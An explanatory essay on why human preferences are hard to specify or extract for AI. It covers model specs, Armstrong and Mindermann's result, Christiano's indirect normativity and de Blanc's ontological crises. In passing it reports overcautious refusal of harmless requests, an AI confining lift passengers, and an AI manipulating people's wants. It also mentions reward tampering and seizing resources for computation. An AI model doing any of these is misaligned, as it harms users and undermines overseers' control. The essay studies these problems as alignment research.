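AI companies already give their models something like a source text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave, although the Spec is written in ordinary English. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a similar list of principles, known as a constitution. In this kind of training, one model judges whether answers follow the principles, and developers use those judgements to train another model. If a principle is unclear, the first model's interpretation of it affects how the second is trained.

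The difficulty appears even with very short sets of rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4 to play a robot that operates a lift and obeys Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, then later let them out, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

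He and colleagues also adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent of them.

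The rules are probably less ambiguous than these figures suggest, because a single dissenting model out of five breaks the consensus. If a rule were clear but each model independently misjudged 15 percent of cases, all five would agree only about 44 percent of the time (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). Error alone would then leave the rule without a consensus in over half of the conversations. The reported figure of 85 percent is harder to explain this way.

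In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for problem cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and an AI judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests.

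Models from different companies have different rules, so some disagreement between them is unsurprising. The more informative test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three other AI models read the Spec and judged whether each answer complied. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 0.7 percent of the cases where the models disagreed least, and in 9.7 percent of the cases where they disagreed most. When five quite different answers all violate the Spec, there may be no answer that complies with it.

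Undefined behaviour makes every target correct, whereas a conflict of this sort leaves none. Zhang and colleagues found that the Spec's instruction to assume the best of users can clash with its safety rules when a request has both a research use and a dangerous one. They also found cases that resemble unspecified behaviour. When asked how to make weapons for self-defence from household items, all the models declined to explain how to build a gun. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others only refused, and the judges accepted both responses.

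The three judges also often disagreed with one another. Each pair agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course that left out evolution and climate change, and a model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the course contained nothing false. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that omitting two well-established theories broke the rule about factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec, not from oversights. They had no panel of human judges for comparison, and the requests were designed to cause trouble, so the study is weak evidence of how often the Spec fails in ordinary use.

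### Define, refuse or appoint an interpreter

People who write languages, laws and rules for AI have tried three remedies for such gaps. The most obvious is to define every case. GCC's wraparound option does this for signed overflow, and government agencies do it when they turn a vague law into detailed regulations. An automatic version by He and colleagues rewrites a rule until simulated readers with different approaches to interpretation agree on what it requires. They report that it made judgements more consistent.

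Human values involve too many cases to define each one. The 3,307 values that Zhang and colleagues used form almost 5.5 million pairs, and the right balance within a pair can change with the situation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version of the Model Spec whose section on refusals was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Spec, they still found requests with risks that this section did not list. Defining a case also means that someone has to decide it. Someone could decide to count choices between gambles but not prices, and the resulting AI would have a definite rule, but on that point it would be following the person who made the rule.

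The second remedy is to refuse undefined cases. Swift programs stop when an integer overflows, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to follow. An AI could similarly decline to act where human preferences are undefined. This avoids inventing a preference, but stopping also has consequences, such as when a server crashes and people lose a service they rely on. Models also refuse requests they should accept. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 had turned down a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology.

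Refusing also requires recognising a gap. Stack missed three of the ten known examples that Wang and colleagues used to test it. Gaps in human values may be harder to spot, because C has a written standard that mentions most of its undefined cases. A milder policy would follow LLVM's treatment of poison, which lets a program carry an undefined result harmlessly as long as nothing important depends on it. An AI could likewise leave a question unsettled and consult people only when it had to act on the answer. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave different answers depending on whether they were choosing or naming a price, so an AI that knew this could get the answer it wanted by deciding how to ask.

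The third remedy is to appoint an interpreter. The C committee has this role when it rules on pointers, and so do courts when they apply a law to new facts. Courts limit their own discretion with precedents and general principles for reading laws. He et al. gave their five AI judges similar principles, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. Judges with no guidance disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. For some rules, though, only a few of the principles reduced disagreement, and judges can agree on a wrong answer.

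OpenAI's revision of the Model Spec in October 2026 moves towards this remedy by relying more on the model's judgement where its instructions don't cover a case. A company could still set firm limits and keep its models under human oversight, but the model would interpret its rules within those limits. This is a little like letting each compiler decide what C means. Programmers already accept that to some extent, and it led GCC to treat one address as holding two values.

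An interpreter is most useful when the source has a meaning that needs to be worked out. When the meaning is missing, the interpreter creates one, and no check against the source can show that it is wrong. For a very powerful AI, it therefore seems safest to combine the last two remedies. The AI would postpone irreversible actions that depend on an unsettled preference, and people would openly choose the interpreter instead of leaving that choice to the translator.

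In Nesov's proposal, the interpreter is the person after full reflection, which keeps the decision with the person whose preference it is. But the translator would then have to carry over how the person reflects as well as the wishes and beliefs they start from, and a small change in how they weigh arguments could alter the answer to every question still open.

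## What would be the source program in a human being?

A compiler works from a program's source text, but nobody has such a text for human preferences. Nesov's proposal therefore needs an account of what the translator should read and what it should preserve. Nesov wanted to preserve what he called syntactic preference, but he never found a way to extract it from a person.

### Ranking strategies instead of outcomes

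People usually describe what they want as things in the world, such as tea, healthy children or an end to malaria. An AI might divide up the world quite differently, so Nesov tried to define preference without referring to the world. He treated an agent as a program on an ordinary computer that receives inputs and produces outputs. A strategy specifies an output for every possible series of inputs. A syntactic preference ranks the strategies from best to worst.

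Suppose an agent wants tea. It sees a light, which is equally likely to be red or green, and then opens one of two boxes. The tea is in the left box if the light is red and in the right box if it is green.

| On red | On green | How often the agent gets tea | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | always | 1st |
| left | left | half the time | joint 2nd |
| right | right | half the time | joint 2nd |
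| right | left | never | last |

Nesov wanted to give an AI the ranking without the column about tea. An AI with the same ranking would pick the top strategy and get the tea, even if neither the AI nor its builders knew what was in the boxes. In a realistic case, the inputs would include everything the agent might learn, so the ranking would also cover what to do after learning that someone had swapped the boxes.

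Nobody could write down such a ranking of strategies as a list, because even an agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals and then makes a single yes-or-no choice has 2^1024 strategies. Nesov had in mind a compact mathematical structure from which an agent could compute a strategy, with more computation giving a better one. The builders could then reintroduce a world in any form they liked. For example, they could imagine the agent running inside every possible "world program" and turn the ranking of strategies into a ranking of what happens in those worlds.

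Compiler researchers also define a program's behaviour by its inputs and outputs. But a preference includes more than behaviour, because it ranks even strategies the agent will never follow.

### When do two agents have the same preference?

To say that a translation preserves preference, we need a test for whether two agents have the same preference. In the 2010 thread, Nesov suggested that they do if they agree on what should be done or thought in each state of mind, where a state of mind includes everything about the mind. whpearson objected that this test would give everyone the same preference. An agent in exactly whpearson's state would want whatever whpearson wants, and whpearson in the state of a "paperclipper", an AI that cares only about making paperclips, would want paperclips.

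The fix is to ask both agents what a third agent ought to do. Let should(A, C) be what agent A thinks agent C ought to do in C's state.

```
A and B have the same preference if, for every agent C:
    should(A, C) = should(B, C)
```

Suppose C is a farm robot with a coil of wire and a broken fence. whpearson thinks the robot should mend the fence, and the paperclipper thinks it should make paperclips. One such disagreement is enough to show that their preferences differ. whpearson had offered a formula like this early in the exchange, but Nesov preferred one in which each agent judged only itself. The paperclipper example changed Nesov's mind, and he accepted whpearson's version as an informal explanation that still needed technical work.

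whpearson still worried that people with a crude picture of the world would be judging what better-informed agents ought to do. Nesov replied that all the agents are programs working on their own computations, so he saw no difference of ontology between them. He expected the test to be uncomputable in general but provable in special cases, which is also the position of anyone who compares two programs.

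The formula compares two preferences once we have each agent's considered verdict about every C. A larger gap is that it doesn't provide a way to get those verdicts from a person, who has never thought about most of these agents and would be wrong about some of them.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai raised three difficulties in another LessWrong discussion, one of which was that people's preferences may depend on the ultimate nature of reality. Wei Dai suspected that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but could not say what to want until it was clear what that meant. Nesov answered that the builders of an AI should be lazy and leave such questions to the AI, which would pursue them in the same sense as the person would. If people know how they would discover their preference, that process already defines it, and nobody has to finish the process first.

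Wei Dai also asked how Nesov would tell a true preference from a mistake. People have limited computing power and faulty hardware, so some of what they do reflects neither their values nor their considered beliefs. Nesov replied with an answer he had reached only a few days earlier. He said that human preference is largely about consequences in the world, and an agent's hardware is part of the world. An AI with a human preference would therefore care whether its hardware was working properly, even though the formal definition doesn't mention hardware.

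That answer reasonably explains why an AI that already has the right preference would guard against later faults, but it doesn't address Wei Dai's question, which was how to keep the person's existing faults out of the preference.

Finally, Wei Dai asked how such an AI would leave anyone better off, since it seemed that it would just build exact simulations of people, who would build another AI to work out their preferences, and so on. Nesov replied that the AI would look for better strategies by the person's own standard instead of copying the person, which he thought would be fairly pointless. It would also hold that standard fixed, whereas a person's values might drift.

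Another reader had also taken Nesov to be talking about copying a person's strategy, and noted that he had not said what kind of analysis would lead from an agent's program to its preference. Nesov agreed, and said his ideas about this were too vague to share. He strongly suspected that an agent's strategy does not determine its preference, and that one has to look at how the agent works inside.

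The box example shows why he might think so. If we ignore ties, there are 24 ways to rank four strategies. Watching the agent tells us which strategy it follows. If we know that it always follows its favourite, only the 6 rankings that put that strategy first remain possible, but if it might be making mistakes, all 24 remain possible.

Wei Dai wondered why extracting a preference automatically would be easier than writing it down. Nesov thought that human values were too complex and detailed for anyone to write down. Wei Dai agreed that they were complex but not that this ruled out writing down a preference, since a person with complicated values might still happily give up most of them for a universe full of pleasure. Nesov answered that people could not know a simplified version was good enough unless they first had something better than a human to judge it.

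### One choice, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a result that supports Nesov's suspicion about behaviour. They modelled a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An AI has to infer both parts from the behaviour.

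Suppose somebody who is offered cake or an apple always takes the cake.

| Reading | Value of cake | Value of apple | Planner | What a helpful AI would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | takes the option with the higher value | cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | takes the option with the lower value | an apple |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes cake whatever the values are | either |

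All three readings predict that the person will choose cake every time, so watching another thousand choices would not show which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagined an AI with the best behavioural evidence possible: it already knew what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

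A wrong guess about someone's values can lead to a large loss. Suppose scores range from −1 to 1, and a person values cake at 1 and an apple at −1. An AI that brings them the apple loses 2 points, the largest possible loss. An AI that tossed a coin would lose 1 point on average whether the rational or the anti-rational reading was true, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half the maximum.

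### Why doesn't simplicity settle it?

The anti-rational reading looks far-fetched, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations to far-fetched ones. To test whether this preference would rule the reading out, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Their argument runs as follows.

```
K(behaviour)         ≤  K(any pair that fits) + a little
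K(indifferent pair)  ≤  K(behaviour) + a little
so
K(indifferent pair)  ≤  K(any pair that fits) + a little more
```

The first line is true because running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the behaviour. The second is true because the indifferent pair is just the behaviour with a reward of zero attached. The indifferent pair is therefore about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour could be.

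The same goes for a perfectly rational pair whose reward function gives 1 point for whatever the person would do and 0 for everything else. On this reading nobody ever makes a mistake, so a recovering alcoholic who relapses wanted to relapse. The anti-rational version only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a sensible account of a person, with ordinary wishes and biases, probably takes a longer program. One of their examples is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In an experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how strong the bias is for each person and product.

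People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. An account of someone's biases therefore contains information about its writer that isn't in the behaviour. This part of the case is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann stated its conclusion as a conjecture.

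A critic on LessWrong replied that they had shown the sensible account to be complex, but not that there was any simpler way to produce human behaviour, so the shortest program for a person's behaviour might still use the sensible account. The critic added that a similar argument would undermine physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions. They could instead use an empty start and a single "law" listing everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

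Armstrong answered that a couple of bits of information would exclude the indifferent pair and similar pairs, but that others almost as bad would replace them. He also pointed out that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account from one with both the reward function and the planner reversed.

I think the mirror image is the harder problem for the critic, because it arises even if the sensible account is the simplest one available. Suppose the two reversals add ten bits to the program. A rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would favour the sensible account by 1,024 to 1. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in instruction for finding the smallest value, and none for the largest, could reverse the odds. Physicists can accept two descriptions that predict the same eclipses, but an AI has to choose between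 the two accounts to decide whether to bring cake or an apple.

Saul Kripke had described a similar puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Their answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Knowing how the person would answer every future question does not settle which rule they are following, because people make mistakes, and we can't call an answer a mistake until we know the rule. We can ask what the designers of a pocket calculator intended, but nobody designed human beings to follow a particular preference. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, which is not all that people want.

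### What would have to be assumed?

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a small number would be enough to infer preferences.

For instance, we might assume that people do much better than chance at getting what they want, and that what they want is fairly simple to state. This would exclude all three readings in their general form. An anti-rational person does worse than chance, and an indifferent person has no goal to do better than chance at achieving. The reward function that rewards whatever the person does is as complicated as the person's whole behaviour. Another LessWrong contributor had the related idea of asking for which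 goal a given agent would count as highly intelligent. But somebody still has to decide how much competence to expect, and if they expect too much, the method will treat bad habits as goals.

*preferences as an instinctive stance* compares such assumptions with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict its behavior. Better predictions are a reason to adopt a stance. Here, though, the aim is to find out what would satisfy the person, and the competing readings all predict equally well, so their predictions give no reason to choose one over another.

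How we interpret a person's behaviour also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI shows someone a manipulative advert, and they buy the product. They may rationally want the product whenever they have seen the advert, or the advert may have overridden wishes that never changed. Both accounts fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI that gave even a small probability to the first account might gain, by its own estimate, from giving people wants that are easy to satisfy.

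*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many assumptions would be enough. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the AI uses them to interpret everything humans have written about wishes and errors. The labels allow the AI to treat a psychology paper as evidence about other humans, rather than only as more behaviour, something that a human typed.

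In the pessimistic case, an AI can't generalise correctly from a few labelled examples. The brain reuses its parts, so the moral concern with purity draws on the emotion of disgust, and preferences and biases probably share parts too. Anchoring is formally very similar to a taste but has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. An AI trained on some examples might form a category that matches the human idea of a preference on those examples but differs from it on others. Armstrong argued that more intelligence would not fix this, because the problem lies in the categories.

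A commenter named Sammy Martin suggested that an AI could get a second source of evidence about bias by comparing what people do with what they say they approve of. People tend to discount the future more heavily in their actions, and if the same preference lies behind both actions and approval, the difference must come from bias. Armstrong found this useful. The comparison would reduce the number of labels needed, though it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

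Nesov's argument depends heavily on what sort of assumptions these are. "People are moderately good at getting what they want" doesn't specify what they want, so builders could rely on it and remain as ignorant as a compiler writer. But "anchoring is a bias" implies that people would rather their spending did not depend on their social security numbers, which is a small piece of the content of human preference. If a translator needs many assumptions like that, its builders will have to understand much of what they are translating.

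### Looking inside the agent

Nesov thought that an agent's inner workings could settle what its behaviour leaves open, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where this seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

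She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call.

```
Alice who wants money:
    estimate her chance of winning from the cards
    if it is more than half, call; otherwise fold

Alice who wants Bob:
    estimate her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour
    if it is less than half, call; otherwise fold
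```

Anyone who could read Alice's program would know which goal she had, if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to work out what the brain's activity represents to find the part that estimates the chance of winning.

The example poses a problem for the compiler analogy. These two programs would behave differently in other hands, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that agents with opposite goals can behave identically in every situation. A compiler treats programs with the same observable behaviour as interchangeable, so a correct compiler could turn one such agent into the other. If preference depends on what happens inside an agent, the usual definition of semantic preservation is too weak to preserve it. The semantics would have to include some inner processes, which again raises the question of which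 ones count.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, Armstrong proposed deriving a person's preferences from their mental models. People imagine situations and label some of the possible actions or outcomes as better than others. One such labelled model might be "if someone is drowning, I should help them", which is clear in typical cases and vaguer in unusual ones. Neuroscientists would find the models, and a further procedure would combine them.

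Another participant called this the most promising approach to learning values at the time, but had several worries. If the AI adopted a person's mental models, it would also adopt their mistakes about engineering. If it replaced the models with better ones, it would need a way to transfer the labels to the new models. The brain also contains models of other people, including their likes and dislikes, and an extraction method would have to avoid treating those preferences as the person's own. The participant expected most neuroscientists to say they could not do any of this within ten years.

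### Whose preference is it?

Even complete knowledge of an agent's inner workings might not be enough to extract its preferences. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a simple imaginary agent as a test for proposals to extract human preferences. The agent has two parts. The "master" stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" stands for the conscious mind and controls everything the agent says and does.

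The master cannot act directly, but it can reward the slave with pleasure, punish it with pain and rewrite its goals. It might make the slave fascinated by number theory because mathematicians have status. If circumstances change, the slave may suddenly feel that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and take up politics, without knowing why. The slave can honestly say that it wants power only to help others, and then lose interest in helping them once it has power.

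Wei Dai invented this agent, so everything about it is known. Its preference is still not obvious, and each of the three answers Wei Dai considered leads to a different AI.

| Whose preference to extract | What the AI would pursue | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as a whole | Health, sex, status and power | Treats everything the agent consciously cares about as a means to something else |
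| The slave | Number theory this year, perhaps politics next year | Depends on the date of the extraction |
| Both, as separate individuals | Some compromise | Wei Dai was not sure what would justify it |

One argument for the first answer is that minds have many subroutines with goals, and we do not normally count a subroutine's goal as something the person wants. An argument for the second is that the slave is conscious and the master is not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. Wei Dai felt that the element of chance in the second answer must be wrong, but a commenter replied that people often meet their partners by accident and love them no less.

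The case for compromise, in another reply, was that a slave whose goals were closer to the master's would need less rewriting. But the agent would be less sincere, and it is more convincing to other people when its conscious part really believes in its ideals. Wei Dai then asked whether the slave would owe the master anything if it could build a powerful AI with goals the slave chose before the master could react. The reply was that neither part of a real mind could function without the other, so it was hard to have reliable opinions about such a redesign.

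Several commenters doubted that people are divided into a master and a slave, and some thought the master was just evolution, with no moral claim on anyone. The model can still be a useful test even if it is inaccurate, because an extraction method that cannot handle an agent with two known parts is unlikely to handle a human brain. Nesov could say that the right answer is whatever the agent would decide on reflection, but would then need to specify which part reflects and whether the master may keep rewriting the slave's goals during that reflection.

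The same discussion anticipated Armstrong and Mindermann's result. One participant suggested listing every possible implementation of every possible goal, including flawed implementations, and checking which matched a given person. The participant then noticed that two goals, each implemented with different flaws, might match the same person, so the method would also need a theory of what counts as a flaw.

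### Copying the whole person

One way to avoid extraction is to copy everything. In whole brain emulation, which nobody has achieved for a human, researchers would scan a brain and run a detailed simulation of it. The source text would be the entire brain, and its instructions would be the workings of neurons. This is much closer to what a compiler does. Researchers would need to know how neurons work and which physical details they could ignore, but they would not have to separate goals from planning or understand any of the person's beliefs. They could also partly test the copy, because the person's friends would notice if it behaved strangely.

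The copy would have the person's errors as well as their values. If the person was vain, forgetful or easily corrupted by power, the copy would be too, and it would include both Wei Dai's imaginary agent and its master. Emulation does not help with errors because faithful translation is not meant to correct the source. It also leaves Wei Dai's question unanswered, since the copy would know no better than the original what to do with the future.

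A copy might at least think faster, or work alongside many other copies. Some people concerned about AI safety have therefore thought it would be good if emulation arrived before other advanced AI, as long as the copy was accurate, the original was benevolent and nobody misused the technology first. Relying on emulation in this way means trusting a particular person instead of a theory of preference, and assuming that the person's values would survive a life very different from any human life so far.

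### Letting a simulated person decide

Paul Christiano combined emulation with Nesov's idea that a process of discovery can define a preference. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to specify such a process precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal by a procedure for finding it. *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, defining the utility of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

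Christiano also presented the proposal on LessWrong in *formalizing value extrapolation*. It starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain, defined as the result of a huge search for a model that explains data from brain scans. In the definition, this simulated person has a computer with unlimited power and can think for as long as they like. They can run simulations, create companions and study moral philosophy. The process finally outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it.

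The AI would only have to reason about what this process would probably output, not run it. Someone might similarly be confident that a thoughtful friend would condemn torture without hearing the friend's argument. Nobody would need to separate the person's preferences from their errors, because the simulated person would have time to do that.

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

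One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* compared the process to kidnapping someone and telling them to spend the rest of their life on a moral question. The prisoner might become resentful or mentally ill, and might even give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making a pleasant environment and a community to work with. But he agreed that the person's values might change in other ways. For example, they might start to care more about hypothetical people after realising that they themselves existed only in a hypothetical situation.

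Other readers thought that one person could not create and organise a whole society without their values drifting, or that the person would use the computer for pleasure and put off the question forever. The person's early decisions about how to live might also affect every later decision. These are doubts about whether the process has a good result, and they apply to any definition of preference as what someone would want after enough reflection.

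Another objection is that the simulated person might be selfish. If people's real values give special weight to themselves, the simulated person could direct the AI to benefit the simulation instead of the original person. When the copy says "my own welfare," it means the copy's welfare, not the original's. An exact copy of a selfish preference is therefore a different preference, and a translator would have to account for that.

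The most relevant objection to Nesov's idea is that the AI might be unable to use the definition. Suppose the builders replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them. The definition now begins with a search for the data that matches the hash, then continues as before. Mathematically, it specifies the same goal. But an AI that could not recover the scans from the hash would learn nothing about what the person would say, and could not even conclude that torture was bad. A person's preference could be definite, like a distant digit of π, and still be unusable by an agent that is supposed to act on it.

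Christiano answered that an AI able to recognise how well humans predict one another could borrow their methods or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with limited computing power could build a usable model of a human from the definition. The critic also did not see what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally.

The AI might also take over the world's resources to get more computing power for predicting the output, before it had learned that the simulated person would object. One reader proposed the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for systems with this flaw. Another thought that an AI able to work out how to satisfy the simulated person could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything, and was more worried that it would never manage to do anything at all.

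A commenter in *an argument against indirect normativity* thought Christiano's approach was misguided, but did not accept every objection to it. The commenter agreed that an outsider might gain control of such an AI through blackmail, but said the same was true of many other designs unless their makers had planned for it.

Christiano later revised the proposal in work on getting AI systems to report what they know. He explained that an AI might gain power without being able to reason about the 2012 definition, and that people in the strange circumstances it describes might reach bad conclusions. The new version relies on people living ordinary lives in the real world, protected by their AI, while they gradually work out what they want. The AI predicts how they would judge their own situation in various possible futures, and aims for one they would approve of. It would need most of this predictive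 ability anyway.

A questioner pointed out that the chain of people might lead into a very unlikely future, which the AI would have had no reason to learn to predict. Christiano hoped to rely on people as similar as possible to those who would really exist. He was less sure what to do if they grew wiser and realised that something had gone wrong in their past. If they reported it, the AI would choose a different future in which they would never exist, so they might prefer to keep quiet.

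## Can preferences survive a change in how the world is described?

Christiano's simulated person would think about the future in human terms, such as friendship and suffering, but a powerful AI might describe the same future in quite different terms. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and categories it uses to describe the world. A goal stated in one ontology does not automatically have a meaning in another.

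In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc gives the example of an AI that has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers know classical physics, so they define temperature by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its new model may not include atoms, and the old definition of its goal no longer refers to anything in it.

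A LessWrong contributor described a more dangerous case. An AI aims to maximize people's pleasure over time, then learns from the theory of relativity that moving clocks run slow. It must then decide whose clock to use and, depending on the answer, might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or ban them from moving.

A goal can be defined in terms of the AI's inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. Some theoretical designs do this by having the agent maximise a reward signal. De Blanc rejected the idea because the builders care about the world, and an agent could get a high reward by tampering with the signal. Nesov's syntactic preference also avoids relying on an ontology, but he had no way to extract such a preference from a person. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes writing a goal as a set of specifications, which the agent matches to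 structures in whatever model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning to try to find a match.

### Matching an old model to a new one

De Blanc wanted programmers to write a goal for a simple model they understood, and a fixed procedure to carry it over to better models. His models have a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state.

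The procedure looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with probabilities attached. If U gives the value of each old state, the new values follow directly:

```
new value of state x  =  average of U over the old states that φ assigns to x
```

De Blanc's procedure ignores the names of the states and looks only at how they behave. It uses a second map, ψ, from old states back to new ones, and compares two routes for every action:

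```
route 1:   new state → act in the new model
route 2:   new state → φ → act in the old model → ψ
```

The maps are good if both routes end in the same place. This is close to Morris's square diagram for compilers, except that nobody knows the maps in advance. De Blanc also required the maps to pass the same test in the opposite direction, and the two models to predict similar sensor readings. A program then searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch.

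He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, can see when it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs was roughly this:

| New square | Old square | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
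| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect, but the match is not perfect. Moving right from square 2 of the new corridor takes the agent to square 3. The second route takes it from old square 2 to old square 3, and ψ then puts it in new square 4 with a probability of about 72 percent. No map could make the two routes agree everywhere, because the corridors have different lengths.

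De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was premature to look for algorithms because choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the paper measured mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard but asymmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

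### When two maps fit equally well

The corridor example has a clear answer because "left" and "right" are different actions, so a map that flipped the corridor would make bad predictions. A simpler world may not have a clear answer. Suppose an agent believes there are two rooms, A and B, that look identical to its sensors. It wants to be in A, and its only action is to go to the other room. It then adopts a new model with two rooms, P and Q, which work the same way.

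| Map | Value of P | Value of Q | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P is A, Q is B | 1 | 0 | none |
| P is B, Q is A | 0 | 1 | none |
| Each is A or B with equal chance | ½ | ½ | 4 bits |

The first two maps are perfect by de Blanc's criterion and give the agent opposite goals. The third would be a cautious compromise, but the criterion rejects it because it makes the agent's predictions worse. A program that started its search at random would end up with one of the first two, and its score would not show that the other was just as good.

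A lamp in one of the rooms would break the tie if both models included it. The real world has many such distinguishing details, so exact ties may be rare. But an AI with very unfamiliar concepts might have few of these details in common with people.

The method also has no way to indicate that the thing a goal refers to is missing from the new model. The Alignment Forum page *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their goals around a new view of life. If an agent's goal was to please God, the search would still find whichever part of the new model had the smallest mismatch, and the agent would try to please that. It would help if the method rejected any result whose mismatch exceeded a limit, much as a translation validator rejects a translation it cannot prove correct, but someone would have to set that limit.

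A new model can also include distinctions that the old goal doesn't cover. Another LessWrong contributor imagined an agent on a line with positions 0 to 9 that prefers higher numbers. The agent discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, so the line runs from 0 to 99. If it maps new positions to old ones by dropping the last digit, it has no preference between 50 and 59 but prefers 60 to both. A preference that increases steadily from 0 to 99 might be closer to what it wanted. Both versions are consistent with the old goal, so choosing between them requires a further preference about how to extend preferences.

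### Wei Dai's two suggestions

In 2010, the year before de Blanc's paper, Wei Dai asked Nesov why ontology should be such an obstacle and suggested two ways around it. Humans seem to translate their preferences from one ontology to another when they have to, so researchers could find out how and program an AI to do the same. Or they could work out the correct final ontology and translate human preferences into that. His candidate was again "all mathematical structures".

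Nesov said he had meant only that the problem needed some solution, and that either suggestion might conceivably provide one. He preferred syntactic preference because it deals with programs and strategies, which are well-understood formal objects, whereas people did not yet know what "all mathematical structures" was supposed to refer to.

The first of the two seems more promising, and it suits Nesov's larger aim because builders could copy the human procedure without knowing what result it would produce. De Blanc also recommended studying that procedure. People apparently had no trouble continuing to want warm rooms after physicists changed their account of heat, but this may be because physics hardly changed how they thought about rooms. The believer's case is harder. Two people who lose the same faith can end up with different goals, and if the outcome depends on their friends or on what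 they read first, there may be no single human procedure to copy.

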